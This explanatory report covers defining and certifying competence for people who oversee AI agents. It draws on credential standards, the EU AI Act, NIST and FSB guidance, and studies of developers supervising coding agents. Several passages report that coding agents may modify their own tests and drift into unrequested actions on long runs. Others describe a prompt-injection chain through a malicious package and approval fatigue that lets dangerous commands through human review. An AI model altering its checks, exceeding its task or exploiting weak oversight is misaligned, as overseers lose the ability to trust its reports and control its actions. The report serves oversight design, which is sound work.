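# Defining and certifying competence for people who oversee AI agents

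## Who oversees AI agents and what a credential is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with software tools as well as producing text. Companies use agents to write and change software, deal with customers and move information between systems. Because an agent can do damage before anyone has read its output, organisations that deploy agents rely on people to check and correct them. An overseer is anyone whose job includes that checking. Overseers often trained for other work, such as software engineering, security or audit. As agents become more capable, employers and regulators have begun to ask what overseers should be able to do and how to verify that they can do it.

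### Operators and auditors

Suppose an online retailer gives a coding agent write access to its website's code and order database. An engineer asks the agent to make the checkout page faster. The agent reads the code, edits several files, runs the tests and proposes to restructure a table in the database. Before the agent started, somebody decided which files and tables it could touch and which actions needed a person's approval. Somebody now has to read the proposal and approve or refuse it. If the agent deletes the wrong records, somebody has to stop it, work out what it changed and restore the data from a backup. The person who does these things is the operator, an overseer who supervises an agent in use by setting its permissions, approving or stopping its actions, and repairing damage.

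The difficulty of the operator's job depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on handing work to agents, lists the properties of a task that should determine how closely it is supervised. These include how easily a person can verify the result and whether a person can undo it. A draft email is harmless until it is sent, but a deleted database or an executed trade may be impossible to reverse. An operator has to recognise such an action before approving it, perhaps after an hour of approving harmless ones. Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a span of control from management theory, where it means the number of workers one manager can handle. They call it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, since an operator who reliably catches one agent's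 mistakes may miss the same mistakes when supervising ten.

An auditor is an overseer who is independent of the people running the agent and examines the system and its safeguards against stated criteria, such as a company policy, a technical standard or a law. At the same retailer, months after the checkout project, an auditor might read the permission settings, sample the approved changes, ask whether anyone has ever tried restoring the backup, and write up the failings. This work requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient and holding to an unwelcome finding when the client objects, but it doesn't require decisions within seconds. A good operator could be a poor auditor, or vice versa, so a single exam for "AI oversight" risks covering neither job well.

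### Competence and the credentials that attest to it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main international standard for bodies that certify people, ISO/IEC 17024. The current edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". For overseers, it helps to define competence more strictly, as the ability to do a defined task to a defined standard under working conditions. For example, the task might be spotting destructive database commands, the standard might be catching nine in ten, and the conditions might be supervising four agents on an ordinary afternoon. ISO distinguishes competence from qualification, which means demonstrated education, training or work experience. A computer science degree and ten years in security are qualifications, which make competence more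 likely but don't establish it.

Credentials differ in who issues them and what the holder had to do to earn them. The comparison below follows Workcred's *How Do Credentials Differ?* (2021), a chart from an American organisation that studies credentials.

| Credential | Who awards it | What it attests | Expiry and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of course completion | Training providers, employers, unions, industry associations | The holder finished a course and, in some cases, passed a test on it | Often no expiry; the awarding body cannot revoke it |
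| Certification | Industry certification bodies | The holder met a standard of competence in an independent assessment | Expires unless renewed; the body can revoke it for incompetence or unethical behaviour |
| Licence | Government agencies | The holder has legal permission to do the work | Generally needs renewal; the agency can revoke it |

People often confuse certificate programmes with certification programmes. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program* distinguishes them by what they test. A certificate programme teaches something and then tests whether participants learned it, while a certification programme tests what candidates can already do, however they learned to do it. A three-day course on supervising agents that ends in a quiz therefore yields a certificate, even if the provider calls it a certification.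 In cybersecurity, the label "certification" is already unreliable. Morris, Spires and colleagues (2024), a working group under NICE, the US government's cybersecurity workforce programme, collected 339 certifications and found that some represented only finished coursework or attendance at a bootcamp.

A licence is compulsory, whereas a certification is normally voluntary but can become compulsory in practice. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025), a handbook chapter, points out that the certification teachers need in the United States is in effect a licence, and that an employer who demands a voluntary certification has arguably made it mandatory. The same could happen to overseers without any legislature creating a licence, for instance if large customers required a particular certification in their contracts, or if companies came to treat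 one as the easy way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is fit to certify people or to audit systems. For example, ANAB (2026), an American accreditation body, accredits certification bodies under ISO/IEC 17024. The draft of that standard's current edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), treats selling training and certifying people within one legal entity as a threat to impartiality, and requires the body to show how it removes or reduces the threat. This matters in a young market, where the firm best placed to write the exam often has a course to sell. But accreditation mainly checks procedure. Cizek, Germuth and colleagues (2016), in *A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs*, warn that a programme can meet every item on their list, including the one for publishing reliability figures, even when those figures are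 very poor.

### How a sound certification is built

The work begins with a job task analysis, a systematic study of what people in a role do. Usually, a panel of practitioners lists the tasks, and a large sample of their colleagues then rates each one for importance and frequency. Margolis and colleagues argue that lists of separate, observable tasks tend to leave out judgement. They prefer to start from the problems practitioners have to solve and the settings where they arise. For an operator, a task list would contain "approve or reject a database change". An analysis of problems would also include cases where the agent's plan reads well but rests on a false assumption about the data. They suggest repeating the study about every seven to ten years, which is better suited to medicine than to a job built around AI agents.

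In *Gulino v. Board of Education*, a case that African American and Hispanic teachers in New York brought in 1996, the court held that the state's teacher test lacked proper validation. Its developers had reviewed teacher-education materials, consulted experts and surveyed teachers, but had not first analysed the tasks of teaching. An oversight exam based on a textbook on AI governance would be open to the same objection.

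The developers use the job analysis to draw up a blueprint, which sets the topics, their weights, and the number and format of questions. A blueprint for operators might give 30 per cent of the marks to setting permissions, 40 per cent to judging proposed actions, and 30 per cent to stopping an agent and repairing damage, provided the analysis supports those weights. Subject experts then write the questions, other people review them for clarity and bias, and the developers try them out on a sample of people similar to the future candidates.

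Most certification exams use multiple-choice questions, which cover a lot of ground in limited time and cost little to mark. But candidates choose from a list of answers, which operators don't have at work. In performance-based assessment, candidates carry out the task itself. Morris and colleagues found performance-based questions in 13 per cent of beginner-level cybersecurity certifications and 31 per cent of expert-level ones. Expense is one likely reason for the low figures. For each task, such as identifying an attacker's methods, developers must decide which knowledge and skills it requires, how a candidate could demonstrate them and what standard to set. One cybersecurity role can contain nearly thirty tasks.

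A more realistic test is not always a better one. Margolis and colleagues give the example of heart sounds. An exam could have medical students examine actors with an electronic stethoscope, or it could play a recording in a multiple-choice question, and the recording probably measures the skill at least as well. By the same reasoning, a short question may be enough to test whether an operator recognizes a dangerous command on sight, but it cannot test the separate ability to notice that command among two hundred safe ones.

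The most common way to set a pass mark is the Angoff method, in which panellists picture a candidate who is only just competent and estimate, for each question, the chance that such a person answers correctly. If one panellist's estimates for a five-question test are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, they add up to 3.5. If a second panellist's add up to 3.1, the average is 3.3, and a candidate needs four right answers to pass. These estimates are hard to make well. Panellists who qualified long ago tend to misjudge what a borderline candidate knows. Panellists may also have a stake in the result, since established practitioners can gain from a high pass mark that keeps competitors out, and trainers from a low one that makes their courses look effective. A panel for agent oversight would have the added difficulty that few people have done the job long enough to know what "only just competent" looks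 like.

A total score also lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. A performance test can prevent this with what the standards organisation ASTM (2018) calls a "gating item", which a candidate must pass to pass the whole test. Halting a misbehaving agent is an obvious choice for a gating item.

Finally, the certification has to expire. In ISO's draft, recertification confirms continued competence. Programmes may require a new exam, hours of further education or contributions to the profession. These are far from equivalent, because a record of courses attended shows only that the person attended. Some American medical boards have replaced the periodic exam with a few questions every month or two, which keeps the content current but means the boards must write new questions every year.

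### Reliability and validity

A reliable exam gives the same person much the same result on another day, with another set of questions or from another examiner. Cizek and colleagues describe separate measures for each of these, and for a pass-or-fail exam the most important measure is decision consistency, which is how often a second sitting would put the candidate on the same side of the pass mark. Some incompetent candidates pass and some competent ones fail, and the certification body can estimate how many but can't tell which ones. Resits increase the chance that an incompetent candidate passes. A candidate who ought to fail but has a 20 per cent chance of passing each time has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. Estimates of reliability are unstable when few people sit the exam, which is a particular problem for new certifications.

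An exam can give perfectly consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular conclusion from a score, so it describes the conclusion more than the test. For example, a score might support the conclusion that someone knows the company's approval policy, but not that they will refuse a bad database change late on a Friday.

Credentials involve two distinct kinds of validity. Content validity is the extent to which the test questions represent the knowledge and skills that the job requires, and most of the evidence for it comes from a careful job task analysis and blueprint. Criterion validity is how well scores predict performance measured separately from the test. For an operator, that separate measure might be the share of seeded faults caught at work, which are errors planted in an agent's output to see whether the overseer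 notices them.

Certification bodies generally have much more evidence of the first sort than of the second. Margolis and colleagues say that licensing and certification scores "are not designed to predict successful performance on the job". The exams exist to establish minimum competence, and on this view they don't need to identify the best of those who pass. That is a fair defence against an employer who ranks applicants by score, but a weaker defence of the credential as protection for the public, because the claim that people who pass are safe to practise is already a claim about how they perform. Employers also read more into a certification than its makers promise. Morris and colleagues note that cybersecurity recruiters filter applications by certification and treat it as a possible sign of future success.

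Margolis and colleagues argue that the best evidence for a credential would show that people who pass perform competently in practice and that people who fail do not. Nobody can collect this evidence for a licence, because people who fail never practise, but it can be collected for a voluntary certification. This is a reason to study oversight certifications before they become compulsory, while certified and uncertified operators still work side by side. The comparison would not be conclusive, because the measure of performance would also need to be justified. Managers may give higher ratings for speed, and a low incident count may mean only that the operator had an easy agent to supervise.

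### The two questions and the evidence on them

Anyone who hires, trains or regulates overseers has to decide which skills operators and auditors should be required to have, and whether a credential can verify that a given person has them. Answering the first question does not answer the second, because people can agree that a skill is necessary even if no affordable exam measures it.

The available evidence is more useful for some of these questions than for others. Laws and standards set what employers must require, which may differ from what the work demands. Researchers can use observations of operators and auditors to build a job task analysis, but not to show that a course would improve their work. That takes experiments that train some people and not others, and these tend to use short tasks and volunteers. Measurement studies can test whether exam scores are consistent and whether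 they correlate with performance, while a published exam outline shows only what the exam covers. Cybersecurity credentials and licensed occupations have existed long enough for researchers to compare holders with non-holders, but the results apply to AI oversight only by analogy. Differences between the two groups may also arise because more capable people seek credentials and would do better work even without them. Skills surveys record which skills employers believe they lack. Studies of how long the effects of training last can inform how often a credential should be renewed so that it is still accurate when an employer relies on it.

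## What laws and standards require of operators and auditors

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. It divides this duty between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Suppose the online retailer with the coding agent also uses an agent to screen job applications. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the duties cover the personnel officer who supervises the screening agent. They probably don't cover the engineer who supervises the coding agent, although that agent can delete the customer database.

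### Oversight duties in the AI Act

Article 14 binds the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the provision, the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough
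- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

This list of skills covers much of an operator's job. The personnel officer might need to know that the screening agent handles foreign qualifications badly, notice when it starts rejecting everyone from one college, and put those candidates back. But the list omits the decisions made before an agent starts work about what it may access and which actions need approval. It also barely covers repairing damage beyond reversing an output. The wording fits a system that makes recommendations for a person to act on better than it fits an agent that acts first.

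The five items also specify what the system must allow people to do, without requiring that anyone have the skill to do it. A provider could ship clear documentation, a readable display and a working stop button to a retailer where nobody knows how to use them.

Article 14 sets a condition on the overseers themselves only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database. When such a system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt where this rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. Requiring a second checker makes the outcome depend less on either person's skill, which helps when the required skill has not been defined.

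The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define competence, set a level or require a test, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It does list competence separately from training, which suggests that a record of courses attended is not enough. Authority and support belong to the post more than to the person who holds it, so even an excellent certification could supply only part of what Article 26 requires. For example, if the personnel officer can recognise an unjust rejection but needs a director's signature to overturn it, an exam would not reveal the retailer's problem.

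Other paragraphs imply further skills. A deployer must monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Someone therefore has to judge when a run of odd results is reason to suspend use, which is harder than knowing how to stop the system.

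Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to every AI system, high-risk or not, so it covers the engineer with the coding agent. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from a German regulator, gives the Act's definition of literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The legislators said that a stringent duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

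The older version of Article 4 did not require a test either. In *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, the European Commission took the view that the article does not oblige companies to measure what employees know. The National Law Review reported that, under the same guidance, companies should document their measures but do not need external certification. More detail may follow, because under the amended article the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on applying the Act, is to recommend common objectives. The two competence frameworks that the regulation gives as examples were written for citizens in general and for primary and secondary schools, so they are unlikely to cover the skills needed to supervise an agent with write access to a database.

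### When the duties begin and which agents they miss

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. The amending regulation postponed both because the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing systems were late. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that already need third-party safety checks, such as lifts and toys, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

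Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the retailer's screening agent goes into service in November 2027 and nobody redesigns it, the retailer may never have to meet the duty in Article 26. Companies often replace the model underlying an agent, so whether an agent stays exempt will often depend on whether that replacement counts as a significant change in design.

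Classification depends on the provider's intended use for the system, not on how much it can do unsupervised. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples from Annex III, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) adds biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement and border management. Neither software development nor ordinary customer service is among these uses. The product route is also narrow, because under the European Union's amendment, a system used only for convenience, automation or quality control, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

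The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft guidance excludes systems intended only for cybersecurity from the critical infrastructure category. An agent that only patches security flaws in an electricity company's network would then fall outside that category, even though a bad patch could cause an outage.

A system on the Annex III list can also avoid high-risk status if it only does preparatory work for a human decision. According to Mayer Brown, the draft guidance allows this for a system that refers a person to relevant data but not for one that makes a specific recommendation. An agent that collects applicants' documents might therefore be exempt, while one that ranks the applicants would not be, even with a person in charge of the ranking. According to Mondaq's summary of the same draft, human involvement cannot remove high-risk status because it cannot change what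 a system is for.

General-purpose agents are the hardest to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. On this reading, two equally capable agents doing identical work on the retailer's database could be classified differently because of how their providers describe them. The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form. Authoritative interpretation is left to the EU's Court of Justice.

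A deployer can also bring an agent within the high-risk rules by giving it a new purpose. If the retailer used an agent sold only for answering customers' questions to rank job applicants, the retailer could take on the provider's obligations as well as the deployer's. Somebody at the retailer, most likely the operator who reconfigures the agent, would have to recognise that the change of task had legal consequences. The five items in Article 14 do not mention this skill.

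### Standards and guidance for operators

Outside the EU's high-risk rules, employers mainly have voluntary texts to work from. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the most explicit about competence. Under its item MAP 3.4, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.4*, organisations should define, assess and document their processes for making operators proficient, along with any relevant technical standards and certifications. Velasco, Pal and Schneider, whose proposal for the EU appears below, describe the framework as recommending only risk training relevant to people's duties, but MAP 3.4 also calls for assessment.

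The suggested actions under MAP 3.4 resemble the early steps in building a certification. An organisation identifies the skills that operators need, writes training materials about the system's known limitations, and develops "certification procedures for operating AI systems within defined contexts of use". It also tests the system with operators under conditions similar to deployment. This certification is probably closer to an internal sign-off than to a credential that a worker can take to another employer. The retailer might certify an engineer to supervise its coding agent on the website's code but not on the payment system. Such a narrow approval can match the work closely, but outsiders have little reason to trust it because the employer chooses the standard and judges whether its own staff meet it.

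NIST also suggests that many operators don't need much technical knowledge of AI. A doctor who uses an AI system contributes medical expertise, and in the framework's guidance NIST considers preserving that expertise a bigger challenge than teaching the doctor how the system works. This is a reason not to give all operators the same syllabus heavy on machine learning. Agents complicate this because the expertise needed varies with the task. An engineer who can judge an agent's code may not be qualified to judge a refund policy that the same agent has rewritten.

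ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. It deals with competence at the level of the organisation. Velasco and colleagues cite it for establishing the practice of recording staff competence. An auditor can use these records to check whether the retailer decided what its operators needed to know and kept evidence that they knew it. The records' usefulness depends on how the retailer assessed its staff.

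The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets standards for the global financial system, addressed agents directly in October 2026. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB's final guidance calls for banks and other firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to supervise agents more intensively in higher-risk uses. A bank might let an agent draft a payment but require approval above a certain sum or for a new recipient. Whoever sets the triggers has to foresee which actions could cause serious harm, an ability that Article 14's list omits. Triggers determine which cases reach a person, but a poorly trained operator can still approve those cases without proper scrutiny.

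The FSB also dropped a recommendation in its June draft that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now tells firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This matters for training because experience of managing people is weaker evidence of competence as an operator than employers might expect. A manager who has watched a new employee do fifty tasks well can reasonably assume that the employee has understood the purpose of the work, but the same assumption about an agent may be wrong.

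### Requirements for auditors

EU law regulates some auditors through the organisations they work for. Certain high-risk systems must be checked by a conformity assessment body before they go on the market, and national authorities decide which bodies are fit to do this. The EU's 2026 amendment created a list of codes for the kinds of AI each body may assess, so that bodies examine only technologies they are competent in. "Agentic AI" is on the list, but it shares a code with any other emerging technology that has no code of its own, so the code does not show how much experience a body has with agents.

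Few agents will face such a check, because the codes cover regulated products and biometric systems but not recruitment, where the Act lets providers assess their own systems. The same amendment allows the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for some AI systems, to appoint independent external experts and auditors, but the paragraph that grants this power sets no qualifications for them.

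In the United States, demand for outside auditors has grown faster than any rules about who they should be. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Under the voluntary accord, the companies are to watch for risks, set up their own controls and have outsiders test those controls.

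The companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines in December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news outlet Semafor, reports dates for four central goals, including hiring auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives 31 December for the auditors and January for standards on controls and for board reviews. The companies are therefore due to choose their auditors before they settle the standards for the controls the auditors will examine, which makes it difficult to tell who is qualified to apply those standards.

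Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had objected a month earlier that the accord does not define who qualifies to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. If a firm helps a developer design its controls, agrees to examine only some of them and issues a favourable report, a customer could easily mistake that report for an endorsement of the whole system.

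Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may carry them out. Readers can check Desai's criticism for themselves by looking for a definition in the accord. The proposed remedies need more caution. They include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation, which Schellman already has and newer competitors may lack. An auditor who is excellent at finding dangerous behaviour in AI models might work for a small research group with no accreditation.

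Desai concedes part of this point by distinguishing two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Few people will have both kinds of expertise, so it may be more realistic to set requirements for an audit team than for each auditor. A personal certification would then need to say which part of the audit its holder can do.

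### Interface's three tiers

The most concrete attempt to turn the EU's duties into requirements for particular workers is *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), from Interface, a European policy research organisation. It sorts people into tiers by how they interact with AI and how much depends on it, regardless of job title, seniority or technical background. Each tier includes the requirements of the tiers below it.

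| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they should know or be able to do | Evidence the employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, baseline | All staff, contractors and service providers | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, and general risks such as fabricated output | Record of awareness training or similar |
| L1, operational | Workers whose role requires them to use AI | The limits of their systems, how to verify outputs, and when to escalate | Training records for each system, with written reasons linking training to risks |
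| L2, oversight | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | Monitoring, recognising malfunction and bias, and knowing when and how to intervene | Documented competence assessment, reviewed at least yearly or when the system changes |

L2 improves on the Act by requiring an assessment, whereas Article 26 requires only that competence exist, and by tying renewal to changes in the system as well as to the calendar. Renewal after system changes is particularly useful for agents, because an operator assessed in January may be supervising a different model with new tools by March, long before a yearly review.

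The tiers are weakest at the boundary between L1 and L2, which follows the Act's definition of high risk. The personnel officer who oversees the screening agent belongs in L2. The engineer who supervises the coding agent seems to belong in L1, where training records are enough, even though a single approval could delete the order database. An employer using the tiers for agents would do better to assign L2 according to how much damage an agent could do and how hard it would be to undo, whatever the legal classification.

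Velasco and colleagues advise against certification for now. They argue that without a validated way to measure learning, a certificate would make untested courses look rigorous and reward box-ticking. The version that Interface updated for the amended Article 4 keeps the recommendation but words it more gently, as "Measurement should precede certification". Britain already awards a government-backed digital badge to people who complete short courses on its AI Skills Hub. The badge is meant to signal competence to any employer, but because people earn it by completing courses, it is closer to a certificate than to a certification.

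The advice to wait creates a difficulty for the proposal itself, because L2 obliges employers to assess competence every year and the authors believe that no validated measure of workplace AI literacy exists. Employers would have to invent their own measures, or, as some presumably would, buy them from the vendors whose courses the authors distrust. Waiting would also delay comparing certified and uncertified operators, which is possible only while certification is voluntary. A pilot certification that employers agreed not to use for hiring or legal compliance seems compatible with the authors' reasoning, since they object to recognising certificates before anyone has tested them.

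### Evidence of compliance and evidence of skill

Employers can satisfy much of this law with paperwork. Sharma, a consultant who has carried out readiness assessments, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams at about a dozen organisations commonly pointed to an organisational chart when asked about human oversight. Sharma wants to see a named reviewer, the limits of that person's authority, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalation and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The organisations had sought help and are not a representative sample, but the list is a fair account of what an inspector could ask for. Only the record of abnormal behaviour would give any evidence of how well the reviewer performs, and it could show no problems because the reviewer never noticed any.

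A legal duty to make operators aware of automation bias does not ensure that they avoid it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines the difficulty of enforcing such a duty. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers leaves design and context inadequately addressed as causes of the bias. An operator can define automation bias correctly in a training session and still approve the hundredth request without reading it. Fewer requests or a second reviewer might work better, and the deployer usually decides both.

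Legal texts are good evidence of what an employer must arrange, and after an accident they give investigators grounds to ask who was in charge and why the employer chose that person. They do not show whether people who meet the requirements catch more of an agent's mistakes. Regulators and courts will not begin to settle what "necessary competence" means in Article 26 before December 2027. Until then, the best guide to what competence is necessary is the work operators and auditors actually do.

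## What operators and auditors of AI agents do at work

Most research on operators has studied software developers, whose field has adopted agents especially quickly. Skills identified from this research will fit the engineer who supervises the retailer's coding agent better than the personnel officer who supervises its screening agent. There is less evidence on auditors, and it comes mainly from the reports they publish.

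### How developers supervise coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports hour-long interviews with 17 developers who used agents at work at least once a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the authors do, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The authors chose heavy users at well-resourced companies and expect less experienced people to have more trouble. They found four forms of oversight: control set in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review. This order partly reflects the interviewers' questions about what people did before, during and after an agent's run.

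Developers control agents in advance through settings and standing instructions. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file explaining the code base to the agent and considered it their most important asset. Others accepted the default settings, and one used an agent that another team had configured, with no say over the model. What developers forbid depends on the failures they have imagined or already experienced, so a newcomer's list will probably be short.

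In joint planning, developers draft a plan with the agent, question it, cut the task into pieces they can test separately, and sometimes write the crucial lines themselves. Knowing what to spell out is hard. One participant imagined describing a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may only add T as a stop, whereas a good programmer would see that the program also needs a setting for the length of the break. Experienced developers also think about security, performance and ease of maintenance without being reminded, but an agent may overlook whatever the plan leaves out. Explaining everything can take more effort than the agent saves, and participants did not always know in advance how much explanation the agent would need.

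Under the AI Act, overseers should monitor a system for anomalies, but these developers rarely watched an agent work. Those who looked at the agent's logs or reasoning mostly skimmed them. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, and one said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because participants gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

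The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the finding about monitoring is probably the most outdated. A year later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) recommended the company's coding agent for large tasks that run for hours. An operator who checks such a run only at the end may find damage that happened near the beginning.

Participants talked most about reviewing agents' work afterward. One read and approved every line of production code because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing took effort because the reviewers had not written the code. One spent a good deal of time working out how the agent's code functioned in order to make a change as small as a font size. When an agent fixes one mistake, it may alter something else, so developers felt they had to review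 everything again after each correction.

To cope, participants took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, accepted code because it passed the tests, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when their answers agreed.

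Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which seems fair given the amount of code, but the shortcuts change the skills an operator needs. An operator who relies on tests must be able to judge whether those tests would catch the mistakes that matter. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that coding agents may modify their own tests, so the operator must also check that the agent has left them alone. Agreement between two agents is weak evidence if both tend to make the same mistake. Reading every line of Go achieves little if the operator cannot judge the quality of the code.

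*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which combines 13 field observations with a survey of 99 people, found somewhat tighter control among developers. All participants had at least three years' professional experience. They planned the work, supervised it actively and gave agents only a few tasks at a time. They kept agents away from core business logic and complex tasks. These limits made supervision easier, and employers may not have kept them as agents have improved.

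*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes three demands on people who supervise coding agents. They have to notice when the work departs from the plan, hold the code to standards beyond whether it runs, and maintain enough understanding of code they did not write. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, and 12 named the erosion of their own understanding. Even so, 11 preferred to check in at key milestones rather than follow every step.

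Operators most need to understand an agent's work when something breaks. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. Their advantage largely disappeared when they had to extend the work without the agent. An operator in that position might halt the retailer's coding agent and then be unable to repair its work.

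The same paper cites a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000, which few people could read carefully every week. In the project the paper examines, reviewing everything was unrealistic, and the operator found other checks by trial and error as failures exposed weaknesses. An exam for operators should therefore give less weight to reading code than its designers might expect, and more to creating checks that work when nobody reads everything.

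### What operators approve and when they interrupt

An agent can run a command or read a password without leaving any sign of it in the code it submits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) therefore separates the review of an agent's code from the approval of its actions. A developer who is good at reviewing code may be poor at approving actions, because approval requests arrive one at a time, often in the middle of other work.

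Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on approvals. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97 per cent of these prompts but rejecting 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented.

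The approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 97 per cent of commands were harmless, a perfect operator would approve exactly that share. A user may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having found a fault in it. To find out whether people notice danger, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

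The testers worked in an artificial environment with no data of their own to lose, so an engineer guarding a real order database might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was making the automated check the default. But neither fact easily explains the decline over a session. That decline suggests that a vigilance test has to last about as long as a working session, since an operator who catches everything in the first ten minutes may catch little two hours later.

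Some dangerous requests also look ordinary. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts wear people down but wants independent confirmation that the automated check can stop prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. In Willison's example, a software package's instructions include fetching a second package before running the tests, and the second package steals data. An operator who knows only which commands are destructive would approve this step, so operators also need the habit of asking where a package came from.

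Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which control the computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python. Such a rule permits almost everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Some of these users presumably understood and accepted the risk, but others may have thought the rule was narrow. An employer could use a short practical test to find out which users understand what their rules allow.

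Experience changes how people use these controls. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a study that Anthropic released in February 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with experience of roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, which would make sense if people learn to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

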